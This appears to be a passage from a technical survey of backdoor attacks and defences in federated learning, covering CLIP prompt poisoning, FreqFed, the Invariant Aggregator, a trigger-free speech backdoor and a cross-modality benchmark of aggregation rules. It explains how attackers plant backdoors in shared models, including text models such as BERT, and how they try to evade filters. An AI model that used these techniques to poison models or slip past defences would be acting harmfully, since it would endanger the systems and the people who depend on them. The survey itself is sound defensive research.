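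In an additional test on CIFAR-10, the server used poisoned data for the initial model but clean data for distillation, and honest training gradually lowered the attack success rate to about 10%. The backdoor had persisted in the other tests because the server trained on the poisoned data in every round. Checking or replacing the generated data is therefore more promising than inspecting the clients.

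### Learned prompts for vision-language models

CLIP, the image-text model that served as a teacher in CLIP-Fed, can itself be the shared model. Clients keep its image encoder $f$ and text encoder $g$ fixed and learn only a prompt $p$. The model assigns an image $x$ to the class name $y$ with the highest similarity:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\ \cos\big(f(x),\,g([p;y])\big),$$

where $[p;y]$ is the prompt followed by the class name. The server averages the clients' prompts.

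*BadPromptFL* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) showed how to attack this system. Malicious clients alternate between adjusting the prompt and adjusting a trigger so that triggered images match the target class. They also train the prompt on ordinary images. The trigger is faint noise over the whole image that changes each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The malicious clients share and average their triggers without involving the server.

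The defence tests covered five image datasets, with non-IID clients and six labelled images per class. The table averages the results over the datasets. It also averages clean accuracy over two versions of CLIP, one with a ResNet-50 image encoder and one with a vision transformer (ViT).

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR, ResNet-50 | ASR, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without a learned prompt | 61.3% | – | – |
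| FedAvg | 80.0% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 80.0% | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| Noise | 59.0% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| FoolsGold | 57.2% | 28.7% | 34.6% |
| Multi-Metrics | 77.8% | 89.0% | 28.8% |

FoolsGold and noise seem to help, but on average they made the model less accurate than CLIP with no further training, so an operator would do better to skip federated training. Multi-Krum preserved accuracy but stopped almost no attacks. The number of parameters, which Chen and colleagues list among the main difficulties, can't fully explain why filters fail on fine-tuned models, since a prompt is tiny compared with a LoRA update.

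The effectiveness of the Multi-Metrics defence depended strongly on the image encoder. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99.9% with ResNet-50 and 6.2% with ViT, although the images, attack and defence were the same. A change of network alone can therefore determine whether a defence appears to work.

Like IBA's triggers, the optimised noise may fool even a model that has no backdoor, so some of the high ASRs may come from the noise rather than the prompt. We can't separate the two effects because Zhang and colleagues don't report the finished trigger's ASR on a model with an honestly trained prompt.

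They also tried Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger for each class and looks for one that is unusually small. It detected nothing on either dataset they tested, even with 500 images. Noise that covers the whole picture violates Neural Cleanse's assumption that the trigger is small. FLIP's search on the clients makes the same assumption.

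## Speech, network traffic, tables and graphs

Different types of data usually go into different types of network. Speech helps separate the effects of data type and network type because it can go into a network built like an image classifier or one built like a next-word predictor.

### From sound to numbers

A recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, often 16,000 per second. Most speech models first convert this list into a spectrogram, a grid that gives the energy of the sound in each frequency band at each moment. In one common set-up, the software cuts the recording into 25-millisecond frames that start every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy of each frame in 40 bands. The bands are narrower at low frequencies than at high ones, as in human hearing. One second of speech becomes a grid of 98 by 40, or 3,920 numbers.

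This grid has the same form as a small greyscale image. A steady tone appears as a horizontal stripe and a cough as a block, which moves to the right if the cough comes later. A convolutional network detects a local pattern wherever it occurs, so it suits spectrograms as well as photographs. Feng and Stiller used such a network to recognise spoken keywords. AudioNet, a model that identifies speakers, is a modified version of the image classifier AlexNet.

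Other speech models read the frames in order with an LSTM, the type of network that Dao and colleagues used to predict words. In speaker verification, the network condenses a recording into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a speaker vector or d-vector. The system accepts a speaker if this vector is close enough to the one on file.

An aggregation rule operates only on model parameters, not on sounds or pictures. If a defence works on photographs but fails on speech, the cause may be the data or the switch from a convolutional network to an LSTM. A researcher could separate the two by training both networks on the same recordings.

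### How FreqFed works

FreqFed is one of the few defences whose designers tested it on many kinds of data. In 2024, Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, in *FreqFed*, proposed comparing clients' models after a discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. The transform rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves. For a weight matrix $W$ with $N$ rows and $N$ columns, the strength of the wave with frequencies $k$ and $l$ is

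$$X_{k,l}=c_k c_l\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}W_{m,n}\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k(2m+1)}{2N}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi l(2n+1)}{2N}\right),$$

where $c_k$ and $c_l$ are scaling constants. Low values of $k$ and $l$ describe gradual changes across the matrix, and high values describe rapid ones. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It applies the transform to the weights of each client's model.
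2. It keeps only the low frequencies, those with $k+l\le N/2$. In a large matrix, this is about an eighth of the numbers.
3. It calculates the cosine distance between every pair of clients from what is left.
4. It groups the clients with HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm that FLAME uses, and keeps the largest group.
5. It averages the models in that group, without clipping or noise.

FLAME requires a group to contain more than half of the models, whereas FreqFed accepts the largest group whatever its size. If six honest clients split into two groups of three, four malicious clients with similar models would form the largest group, and FreqFed would accept only their models in that round.

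### What frequency means for weights

Neighbouring values in a sound or a photograph are related, but the neurons in a hidden layer have no such order. Shuffling them and rearranging the next layer to match changes the network's weight frequencies without changing what it computes. For example, the four weights (4, 3, 2, 1) transform into about (5, 2.2, 0, 0.2), which is concentrated almost entirely in the two lowest frequencies. Reordering the weights as (4, 1, 3, 2) gives about (5, 0.8, 1, 1.8).

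Fereidooni and colleagues look at low frequencies because earlier research found that most of the energy in a model's weights lies there, and that networks learn low frequencies before high ones. They expect a backdoor to shift energy within the low frequencies because it forces the model to learn an additional, artificial pattern.

The second reason mixes up two meanings of frequency. The finding about learning concerns how quickly a network's output varies as its input changes, not how its weights vary along a row. The first reason is more plausible for image filters, where neighbouring weights correspond to neighbouring pixels. Neither reason explains why the order of hidden neurons, which is arbitrary, should matter.

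FreqFed can work even if the order of neurons in a model is arbitrary. All clients start the round from the same shared model, so their neurons are in the same order and their frequencies are comparable. With the usual scaling, the full transform leaves the distances between models unchanged, so any benefit must come from discarding the high frequencies. If the order is arbitrary, discarding them is much like comparing the models on a random eighth of their directions, which roughly preserves distances when there are many directions. FreqFed would then be close to FLAME's clustering step without the noise. One test would be to shuffle the weights in the same way for every client before the transform and see whether FreqFed still works as well, in which case frequency would not be the reason it works.

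A later defence, *FLAegis* (2025), filters clients without a frequency transform, then applies one during aggregation to limit the influence of malicious clients that the filter missed.

### FreqFed on five kinds of data

Fereidooni and colleagues tested FreqFed on images, next-word prediction, network traffic, speech and graphs. The table gives one result for each.

| Data | Network | Malicious clients | ASR: no defence | ASR: FreqFed | Clean accuracy: no attack / FreqFed |
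|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Small ResNet-18 | 30% | 100% | 0% | 92.1% / 91.9% |
| Reddit posts | LSTM | 25% | 100% | 0% | 22.6% / 22.6% |
| Network traffic | GRU | 25% | 100% | 0% | 96.7% / 96.5% |
| TIMIT speech | LSTM | 30% | 100% | 0% | 96.3% / 95.1% |
| PROTEINS graphs | GCN | 49% | 65.3% | 0% | 78.6% / 78.6% |

The network traffic came from household devices connected to the internet. A GRU, a recurrent network similar to an LSTM, learned to recognise normal traffic and flag anything else. The attacker wanted it to accept traffic from Mirai, malware that takes over such devices. This is a semantic backdoor because Mirai's unaltered traffic is the trigger. Averaged over 12 types of device, the undefended model missed 98.5% of Mirai's packets, and the model with FreqFed missed none.

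TIMIT contains ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, and each speaker was one client. The triggers were quiet tones, each at a single frequency. Fereidooni and colleagues argue that these low-frequency sounds made the poisoned models stand out in the low frequencies of the weights. They again treat the frequency of the input and the frequencies of the transformed weights as the same thing. A tone mainly affects one or two of the 40 input bands, and a change at a single position in a row of weights spreads over all frequencies of the transform.

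A graph consists of points, called nodes, and the links between them. In the PROTEINS dataset, the nodes are amino acids, and the model decides whether a protein is an enzyme. It uses a graph neural network, in which each node combines information from its neighbours. The attacker's trigger was a small group of linked nodes added to the graph. The tests of FreqFed covered three datasets and five networks, all with 49% malicious clients. Without a defence, the ASR ranged from 65.3% to 100%, and FreqFed reduced it to 0% in all 15 combinations.

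These zeros are hard to take literally. One of the networks classified only 64.8% of the proteins correctly before any attack, yet its ASR was also 0%. With two classes, that means it never misclassified a triggered graph of the other class as the target, so all its errors were target-class graphs assigned to the other class. This could happen in one model but hardly in all 15, so the tests may not have used the usual definition of a successful attack. The large drops in ASR still suggest that FreqFed removed the malicious clients, but the zeros aren't comparable with ASRs from other papers.

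### FreqFed against older defences

Fereidooni and colleagues also tested nine older defences on three of the datasets, with 25% of clients malicious and using the constrain-and-scale attack. The table shows seven of these defences. BayBFed is a filter that compares probability distributions estimated from the clients' weights.

| Defence | Reddit: clean accuracy / ASR | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy / ASR | Network traffic: clean accuracy / ASR |
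|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6% / 100% | 56.0% / 100% | 85.4% / 100% |
| Krum | 21.3% / 100% | 23.9% / 100% | 91.0% / 100% |
| Median | 22.1% / 0% | 45.1% / 0% | 89.6% / 100% |
| Clipping and noise | 14.7% / 17.8% | 75.5% / 0% | 75.8% / 86.6% |
| BayBFed | 22.5% / 0% | 86.3% / 0% | 95.3% / 100% |
| FoolsGold | 22.5% / 0% | 77.6% / 0% | 95.7% / 0% |
| FLAME | 22.5% / 0% | 85.6% / 0% | 96.1% / 0% |
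| DeepSight | 22.6% / 0% | 83.9% / 0% | 96.5% / 0% |
| FreqFed | 22.6% / 0% | 86.5% / 0% | 96.5% / 0% |

FreqFed, FoolsGold, FLAME and DeepSight all held the attack success rate to 0% on all three datasets, although the paper calls FreqFed the only defence that was effective on all of them. FreqFed's advantage is in accuracy on clean data. On CIFAR-10 it was nine points more accurate than FoolsGold, but less than one point more than FLAME.

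The median and BayBFed stopped the backdoor in photographs and text but failed completely on network traffic. An operator who chose either based on image results would have had no protection on network traffic. The median's success on Reddit is also unexpected, since it did little against inserted sentences in text classifiers. Word embeddings may explain this, since the median erases changes to rare words made by only a minority of clients.

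The experimental settings probably suited defences that use clustering. FLAME held the attack success rate to 0% here, although it had failed on the same photographs in the benchmark by Dao and colleagues. Other researchers have also had mixed results with FreqFed, as the tests on fine-tuned language models showed.

### Attackers who know about FreqFed

An attacker who knows the defence can try to imitate the low frequencies of an honest model. Fereidooni and colleagues tested this by adding a term to the attacker's training objective for the cosine distance between the low frequencies of its model and those of an honest one. The attacker either knew the honest clients' models or trained an honest-looking model on its own data. In both cases, FreqFed reduced the attack success rate to 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-10, from 93.8–100% without the defence. However, the evasion term had only 30% of the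 weight in the objective in the reported tests. An attacker would normally increase that weight until the model got past the filter or lost the backdoor.

Another attacker tried to hide the backdoor in the high frequencies. After each pass over the data, it replaced the low frequencies of its model with those of a clean model. The ASR was 0% even without a defence, so the experiment didn't test whether FreqFed would stop a working attack of this kind. Fereidooni and colleagues conclude that a backdoor can't be planted without changing the low frequencies. The attack may instead have failed because each replacement undid part of the training. Removing the low frequencies from every training step would let the model adapt to the restriction as it learned.

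In the toughest reported test, all malicious clients sent nearly identical models, which should form a tight group, while each honest client had images of only one class, which should scatter the honest models. FreqFed still kept the ASR at 0% with up to 49% malicious clients, because the honest models ended up in one group. Fereidooni and colleagues suggest that honest clients move the model in a common direction even when their classes differ. Chen and colleagues suspected the opposite for language models, where honest updates seemed to scatter and malicious ones to cluster. Whether a filter that keeps the largest group works depends on which pattern holds for a given model.

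### Agreement on signs

*Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks* (Wang, Koyejo and colleagues, 2024) instead treats each parameter separately. The paper starts from the fact that a well-trained network often sits in a flat region, where changing many parameters barely affects its accuracy. Honest clients send only small updates to those parameters, so a malicious client can outweigh them without sending anything conspicuous.

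They demonstrated this with one malicious update to an image network of 11.7 million parameters. They kept its 1,000 largest entries and replaced the rest with those of an honest update. This raised its cosine similarity to the honest update to 0.983 but slowed the backdoor's progress by only 3.85%. Zhang, Su and Sun had found that text backdoors were hard to filter because they were concentrated in a few parameters of a large model. The image backdoor was just as concentrated, which suggests that the size of the network matters more than whether it processes text.

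The Invariant Aggregator uses the signs of the updates, as RLR does, and combines them with a trimmed mean:

$$\theta_j^{t+1}=\theta_j^t+m_j\cdot\operatorname{TrMean}\left(\Delta_{1,j}^t,\dots,\Delta_{K,j}^t\right),\qquad m_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\left|\frac1K\sum_i\operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{i,j}^t)\right|>\tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If too few clients agree on the sign, the parameter stays as it is. RLR would reverse the step, which can help the attacker. If the attacker sends −0.1 but the average is still +0.5, RLR moves the parameter by −0.5, in the attacker's direction. The trimmed mean is necessary because an outlier can reverse the average even when most clients agree. If nine honest clients send +0.01 and the attacker sends −0.20, the signs agree well enough to pass a threshold of 0.6, but the plain average is −0.011, while the trimmed mean is +0.01.

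Wang and colleagues tested the rule against the edge-case attack on CIFAR-10, tweets and a table of phishing emails. Each task had 100 clients, of which 20% were malicious for images and emails and 10% for tweets. Each email had 45 numerical features describing the sender's reputation. The attacker raised one feature, which is zero in most emails, to 0.2 and relabelled the email as harmless.

| Aggregation rule | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy / ASR | Tweets: clean accuracy / ASR | Phishing: clean accuracy / ASR |
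|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 71.8% / 0% | 73.1% / 9.5% | 99.9% / 0% |
| FedAvg | 67.9% / 71.7% | 72.2% / 44.0% | 99.9% / 99.9% |
| Krum | 14.0% / 27.5% | 57.9% / 76.6% | 99.9% / 99.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 68.7% / 51.2% | 72.8% / 64.0% | 99.9% / 99.9% |
| Clipping and noise | 45.4% / 82.8% | 66.7% / 37.4% | 99.9% / 99.9% |
| RLR | 65.9% / 45.0% | 63.9% / 44.7% | 99.9% / 99.9% |
| FLTrust | 67.1% / 57.4% | 69.1% / 47.3% | 99.9% / 33.3% |
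| FLIP | 66.7% / 25.0% | – | 99.9% / 0% |
| Invariant Aggregator | 67.7% / 0.1% | 68.7% / 29.6% | 99.9% / 0% |

On tweets, ten of the eleven older aggregation rules tested left the attack success rate higher than plain averaging did. The Invariant Aggregator lowered it by 14.4 points, although the paper's text gives a reduction of 41.7%. Wang and colleagues suspect that text offers less for clients to agree on, because the sentiment of a tweet depends on the whole sentence, whereas a car has much the same shape in every photograph. They didn't test this explanation, and the difference could also come from the tweet model, which was an LSTM rather than a convolutional network. FLIP has no result on tweets.

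The phishing results are less precise than they look. Every ASR in that column is close to 0%, a third, two thirds or 100%, which is what averaging three all-or-nothing runs would produce. The attack changes a single feature, so the model has only one thing to learn and seems to learn it fully or not at all. Still, both parts of the defence were necessary. With the sign test or the trimmed mean alone, the ASR was 99.9% on phishing, and 65.5% and 51.2% respectively on CIFAR-10.

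The rule also remained effective when attackers colluded or enlarged the parts of their updates that passed the sign test. In the worst case, the attack success rate rose to 4.9% on images and 33.5% on tweets but stayed at 0% on phishing.

### One threshold for each dataset

The defence produced these results on all three modalities without redesign, but with a threshold of 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on the other two datasets. Wang and colleagues initially based the threshold on the share of malicious clients, then raised it where they needed more robustness. The operator of a real server knows neither that share nor whether a backdoor has got through.

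The choice of threshold makes a large difference. Suppose 20 clients take part, four of them malicious, and a parameter matters so little to the other 16 that their updates to it are equally likely to be positive or negative. With a threshold of 0.2, the attackers need at least nine of the 16 to agree with them by chance, which happens in about 40% of rounds. With a threshold of 0.6, they need at least 13, which happens in about 1% of rounds.

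However, a high threshold could let the attackers stop the model from learning. If all 16 honest clients agree on a parameter and the four attackers oppose them, the agreement is $(16-4)/20=0.6$, which doesn't exceed the threshold. For this amount of trimming, the paper's proof of robustness uses a threshold of 0.5, which matches neither setting.

Like the median, a threshold of 0.6 would stop a text model from learning rare words. The tweet model used pretrained GloVe word embeddings. If these stayed fixed during training, the problem did not arise in the test, and a model that learns its own embeddings could do worse.

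### A speech backdoor without a trigger

Speech backdoors are usually triggered by a sound added to the recording, but GhostB, the attack Xu, Xu and Zhang (2024) present in *Sample-Independent Federated Learning Backdoor Attack in Speaker Recognition*, adds nothing. The malicious client picks a neuron near the model's output and a value that the neuron rarely takes, for instance on one recording in a thousand. In every third training pass, the client forces the neuron to that value and trains the model to output the attacker's chosen speaker. Afterwards, any ordinary recording that gives the neuron this value activates the backdoor.

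Xu and colleagues drew ten clients per round from 3,000, always including one attacker, and used plain averaging. They report an ASR of 100% on three speech datasets, but this counts only the recordings that activated the backdoor, which were between 0.13% and 0.85% of the total. The attacker can't choose which recordings activate it. A system that checks 10,000 voices a day would wrongly recognise between 13 and 85 of them as the attacker's target speaker, which is serious for a bank but of limited use to an attacker who wants to get in at a particular moment.

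Trigger inversion would have nothing to reconstruct with GhostB, because no fixed sound activates the backdoor. Filters on updates could in principle still detect the malicious client, since it trains differently from the others. Very little of this depends on speech, since GhostB works inside the network, and Xu and colleagues say it could be used in other fields. They chose speaker recognition because mistakes there can let the wrong person into an account or through a door.

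### Cleaning the sound

*Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two defences for federated speech models that work on recordings instead of updates. In a 2023 method by Chen, Ke and colleagues, each device trains a second model by distillation, uses it to spot suspicious recordings when the system is in use, and then cancels the features that belong to the trigger. Wu and colleagues filter the sound by frequency, first removing everything below 18 Hz and above 20,000 Hz, where people can't hear a trigger, and then everything outside the range of the human voice.

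The frequency filter relies on speech occupying a limited range of frequencies. Photographs have no equivalent limit, since any pixel value may be legitimate. Even for speech, the filter stops only some triggers. Software that records 16,000 measurements per second captures nothing above 8,000 Hz, so the filter has no ultrasound to remove. A cough would pass through because it lies largely within the range of the voice. So would triggers made by changing a speaker's pitch, timbre or emotional tone, several of which Wen and colleagues list among recent attacks.

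Both methods leave the backdoor in the shared model and try to keep it from activating. They therefore work with secure aggregation, but they protect only the devices that run them. Wen and colleagues also describe SpeechGuard, which adapts the image defence STRIP to audio. STRIP distorts an input in many ways and flags it as suspicious if the model's answer never changes. SpeechGuard kept this idea but had to replace the distortions with ones suited to audio.

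### The same defences outside federated learning

More systematic evidence on images, text and sound comes from ordinary training, in which one party has all the data. In *BackdoorMBTI*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran seven defences on CIFAR-10 photographs, SST-2 film reviews and spoken commands. They used ResNet-18 for the photographs, BERT for the reviews and a small convolutional network for the commands, and poisoned 10% of the training examples. The table averages results over four attacks per modality, except for ABL on sound, which has results for only three.

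| Defence | Images: clean accuracy / ASR | Text: clean accuracy / ASR | Sound: clean accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% / 94.3% | 86.1% / 98.8% | 88.9% / 93.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 78.7% / 5.5% | 79.1% / 29.3% | 90.4% / 8.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 58.9% / 14.4% | 50.9% / 75.0% | 57.0% / 16.4% |
| CLP | 49.9% / 20.5% | – | 88.9% / 93.3% |
| ABL | 41.0% / 0.4% | 46.3% / 44.6% | 37.5% / 72.8% |

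Fine-tuning, which continues training on clean data, removed most of the backdoor in all three modalities. It appears less effective on text mostly because of how ASR was measured. One text attack had an ASR of 100% without a defence, yet the model classified 51.5% of the same triggered reviews correctly, which is possible only if about half of those reviews already belonged to the target class. After fine-tuning, the ASR for this attack was 49.8%, roughly what a perfect defence would leave. For the other three text attacks it averaged 22.4%, close to the 20.5% of ordinary reviews that the models misclassified anyway.

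The pruning methods' failure had more to do with architecture. Fine-pruning and CLP both search a network's batch-normalisation layers for suspicious parts, and BERT has no such layers. After fine-pruning, BERT's accuracy was 50.9% for every attack, which suggests that it gave all reviews the same answer. The ASR was either 0% or 100%, depending on that answer. On sound, CLP changed neither the accuracy nor the ASR by more than 0.1 percentage points, so it probably pruned almost nothing.

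ABL tries to find poisoned examples during training and make the model unlearn them. It is the clearest case of a defence that stopped backdoors on images but not on other types of data, and even on images it cut the model's accuracy by almost half.

These results don't establish how defences transfer in federated learning. The seven methods inspect training examples, inputs or a finished model, and none compares updates from different clients. The tests also ended with fine-tuning, whereas malicious clients in federated training can plant the backdoor again in the next round. A server could still fine-tune the model after training if it had clean recordings or reviews. Fenaux and colleagues tried a similar repair step in federated learning, but only on images.

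## The same defences compared on four kinds of data

Most comparisons between modalities have combined results from different papers, or from tests with different numbers of clients and different splits of the data. Feng and Stiller kept these settings the same in their CACTUS study of September 2026, which ran six attacks against nine aggregation rules on speech, text, tables and photographs of faces.

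### The experiment

Each main test ran for 20 rounds with ten nodes, three of them malicious, and no server. Every node exchanged models with all the others, and the data was IID. The data, networks and triggers were as follows.

| Modality | Data | Network | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Spoken keywords | ResNet-18 | A cough |
| Text | 12,503 Reddit titles about the war in Ukraine, labelled as taking the Ukrainian, the Russian or neither point of view | DistilBERT | Added words about a source, caption or piece of evidence |
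| Tables | 342,106 records of a small computer's behaviour over 30 seconds, either normal or under one of eight kinds of malware | Small fully connected network | Five of 31 values moved toward those typical of normal behaviour |
| Images | Faces with four hair colours | ResNet-18 | Sunglasses |

The target classes were the word "stop", the Russian point of view, black hair and, apparently, normal behaviour.

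CACTUS is also the name of the study's new attack. A malicious node measures how adding the trigger to examples of the target class changes the model's internal representation of them. It then applies the same change to the model's representations of other classes and trains the model to classify the results as the target class. The triggered training examples keep their correct labels, so someone inspecting the data would find nothing mislabelled.

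The other attacks were SABLE, Neurotoxin, BadNets (an early attack that trains on triggered examples), LP-Attack (which poisons the layers most important to the backdoor) and Batman (which aligns the malicious model with what honest models have learned).

Eight of the nine rules have appeared in earlier sections. The ninth, Sentinel, is a defence for networks without a server. Feng, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, in *Sentinel*, published it in 2024, and Stiller was one of them. A node first drops any neighbour whose model has a low cosine similarity to its own. It then measures the error of the remaining models on a small sample of its own data and gives neighbour $j$ the weight

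$$w_j=\exp\left(-\frac{\max(\bar\ell_j-\bar\ell_i,\,0)}{\bar\ell_i}\right),$$

where $\bar\ell_i$ and $\bar\ell_j$ are the average errors of its own model and the neighbour's over the rounds so far. Very low weights become zero. Finally, the node shrinks any model that is longer than its own and averages the results.

If a node's own error is 0.2, a neighbour with an error of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.61 and one with an error of 0.6 gets 0.14. A backdoored model that does as well as the node's own model on ordinary data gets the full weight of 1, so only the other two steps can stop it.

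### Results by rule and modality

The table gives the ASR of the CACTUS attack, averaged over the honest nodes.

| Aggregation rule | Speech | Text | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 95.4% | 78.2% | 46.0% | 32.4% |
| Median | 87.5% | 78.2% | 36.4% | 45.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 95.5% | 78.6% | 42.4% | 40.2% |
| Krum | 0.5% | 78.6% | 7.7% | 2.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.4% | 28.2% | 4.5% | 2.9% |
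| DnC | 2.0% | 65.1% | 28.6% | 18.6% |
| FLAME | 85.5% | 79.8% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
| FLTrust | 1.5% | 73.7% | 25.9% | 32.7% |
| Sentinel | 92.7% | 79.5% | 35.0% | 3.6% |
| Average | 51.2% | 71.1% | 25.7% | 20.3% |

Krum, Multi-Krum, Sentinel and FLAME all held the ASR below 4% on faces, so an operator who had tested only on faces would probably choose one of them. On text, three of the four offered no protection. On speech, Krum and Multi-Krum worked, but FLAME and Sentinel failed. Multi-Krum had the lowest or second-lowest ASR on every modality, but its ASR on text was still 28.2%.

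FLAME and Sentinel worked on faces and failed on speech, while FLTrust did the reverse. Both tasks used ResNet-18, so the type of network can't explain these differences. The strength of the attack might explain part of them, since the ASR under plain averaging was 95.4% on speech but only 32.4% on faces.

On text, Krum did much worse than Multi-Krum. Krum adopts a single node's model, so one wrong choice gives every honest node a backdoored model. Multi-Krum averages several models, which dilutes any malicious model it selects. The results were similar for LP-Attack on faces, where the attack success rate was 72.2% under Krum and 13.7% under Multi-Krum.

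Krum's failure on text fits Zhang, Su and Sun's explanation that ordinary differences between large text models can hide a backdoor. It doesn't confirm that explanation, because Feng and Stiller didn't measure how far the malicious text models were from the honest ones.

Sentinel's results are much worse than those in the original paper by Feng and colleagues, which also used ten fully connected nodes. With IID data, they found almost perfect protection on tweets, shopping records and two sets of small greyscale images, even when 80% of nodes were malicious. But their triggers were cruder. The text attack replaced the first three word vectors of a tweet with zeros, and the table attack set seven columns to 1. Such attacks may change a model enough for the similarity filter to detect, whereas CACTUS may not.

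### Do the rankings agree?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two lists order the same items. It is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With $n$ items, none of them tied, the formula is

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks. The correlations below are this reference's own calculation from the table above. They leave out FedAvg and give rank 1 to the lowest ASR. The working for images and tables is as follows.

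| Aggregation rule | Rank on images | Rank on tables | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Multi-Krum | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sentinel | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| FLAME | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| DnC | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| FLTrust | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Median | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The squares add up to 24, so $r_s=1-(6\times24)/(8\times63)=0.71$. The same calculation, adjusted for ties on text, gives these results for all six pairs.

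| | Speech | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.60 | −0.07 | 0.71 |
| Speech | – | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Text | – | – | 0.18 |

The ranking of defences on images thus resembles the rankings on tables and speech but not the one on text. The text ranking, however, is about as close to the speech ranking as the image ranking is.

Eight rules are too few for firm conclusions. Two unrelated orderings of eight items have a correlation of at least about 0.74, positive or negative, roughly one time in twenty. Of the six pairs of data types, only the correlation between speech and tables exceeds this. There are also fewer than eight independent comparisons, because Krum and Multi-Krum share a distance score, and the median and trimmed mean both remove extreme values.

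Many of the ranks on text also depend on tiny differences. For every rule except FLTrust and Sentinel, the text ASRs of all six attacks are multiples of 1/238, which suggests that the test used 238 titles. If so, the median and Krum differ by one title, and five of the eight defences are within about four titles of each other. Treating these five as tied changes the correlation between the image and text ranks from −0.07 to 0.16. The ranks of the four best rules on faces are also uncertain, because their ASRs differ by only 1.3 percentage points.

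A defence can also rank similarly on two kinds of data but fail on only one. FLAME ranks fourth on faces, with an attack success rate of 3.9%, and fifth on speech, with a rate of 85.5%.

The pattern holds for two other attacks, although less clearly. With LP-Attack, the correlation is 0.86 between images and tables and 0.37 between images and text. With BadNets, the correlations are 0.57 and −0.34. Many of the ASRs used for these rankings are so low that they may reflect ordinary errors rather than backdoors.

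Changing the attack affects the ranking of defences at least as much as changing the modality. On faces, the rankings under CACTUS and LP-Attack have a correlation of −0.64. With the same photographs and network, Krum is the best of the eight defences against CACTUS and the worst against LP-Attack. An operator who knows that a defence works on the right modality therefore still needs to check which attacks the tests included.

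### How much of the text result is the backdoor?

The high ASRs on text may partly come from the trigger itself. Words about a source or a piece of evidence could make even a model without a backdoor more likely to classify a title as typical of the Russian point of view. The 2022 paper *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* separates such errors from the backdoor's effect by comparing language models trained on clean data with ones trained on poisoned data.

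Feng and Stiller ran such a control, with no malicious nodes, but report only its clean accuracy on speech, not its ASR. The other attacks are a rough substitute. The table gives each attack's ASR averaged over the nine rules.

| Attack | Speech | Text | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.4% | 75.6% | 23.2% | 5.6% |
| SABLE | 0.4% | 66.0% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| LP-Attack | 1.8% | 44.5% | 8.5% | 14.2% |
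| Neurotoxin | 0.2% | 26.9% | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Batman | 1.6% | 76.1% | 22.3% | 6.4% |
| CACTUS | 51.2% | 71.1% | 25.7% | 20.3% |

BadNets was slightly more effective than CACTUS on text but had almost no effect on speech. Either a text backdoor is very easy to plant in this setting, or the added words produce much of the effect even without a backdoor.

Neurotoxin seems to have planted no working backdoor on speech, tables or faces, where its ASR was at most 5.5% under every rule. If it also failed on text, its ASR there approximates the rate without an attack. That ASR was 5.9% under Krum and between 26% and 33% under every other rule. Multi-Krum's 28.2% against CACTUS on text could then mean that it blocked the attack completely.

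The estimate assumes that Neurotoxin used the same trigger and had no effect on text, and neither is certain. Still, a baseline of 33% would leave about 45 percentage points of Krum's 78.6% ASR unexplained. Krum therefore probably does fail on text, although the ASR overstates how badly.

### What else differed between the tasks

The networks, triggers and numbers of classes differed between modalities, and so did the attack. Feng and Stiller chose the weight of the main attack term separately for each task, from 0.1 on speech and tables to 1 on faces. The malicious nodes drew on 393 pairs of triggered and untriggered examples for text and 24,326 for tables.

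Twenty rounds may also have been too few for some tasks. Under plain averaging on speech, the ASR of CACTUS was 3.7% after five rounds, 31.4% after ten, 81.6% after 15 and 95.4% after 20. If the backdoor spreads more slowly on faces, the 32.4% in the main table might have kept rising with more rounds. A longer test could then change the gap between modalities and the ranking of the defences.

Clean accuracy is also missing for text, tables and faces, so we can't tell whether a rule achieved a low ASR on them by blocking the attack or by producing a poor model. On speech, clean accuracy stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the control on average.

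None of the attacks in the main table adapted to a particular defence. Feng and Stiller tested one that did, on speech, in which malicious nodes limited their updates to 1.25 times the length of an update trained on clean data. The ASR rose from 0.5% to 34.1% under Krum but fell to 0.7% or less under every other rule, so an attacker would have to know that the network uses Krum before choosing this version. Still, Krum's excellent result on speech depended partly on the attacker not planning for it.

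### More nodes, other networks and non-IID data

Most further tests used speech data and averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over all nine rules. The default setup had ten fully connected nodes, 30% of them malicious, and IID data.

| Change from the ordinary case | ASR on speech | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2% | 96.3% |
| 10% malicious | 1.1% | 96.3% |
| 50% malicious | 81.6% | 96.3% |
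| 20 nodes | 33.7% | 95.1% |
| 50 nodes | 6.0% | 92.0% |
| Ring of ten nodes | 15.2% | 94.2% |
| Random network, four neighbours on average | 43.5% | 95.6% |
| Random network, six neighbours on average | 55.3% | 96.2% |
| Non-IID data, $\alpha=0.1$ | 11.3% | 64.7% |

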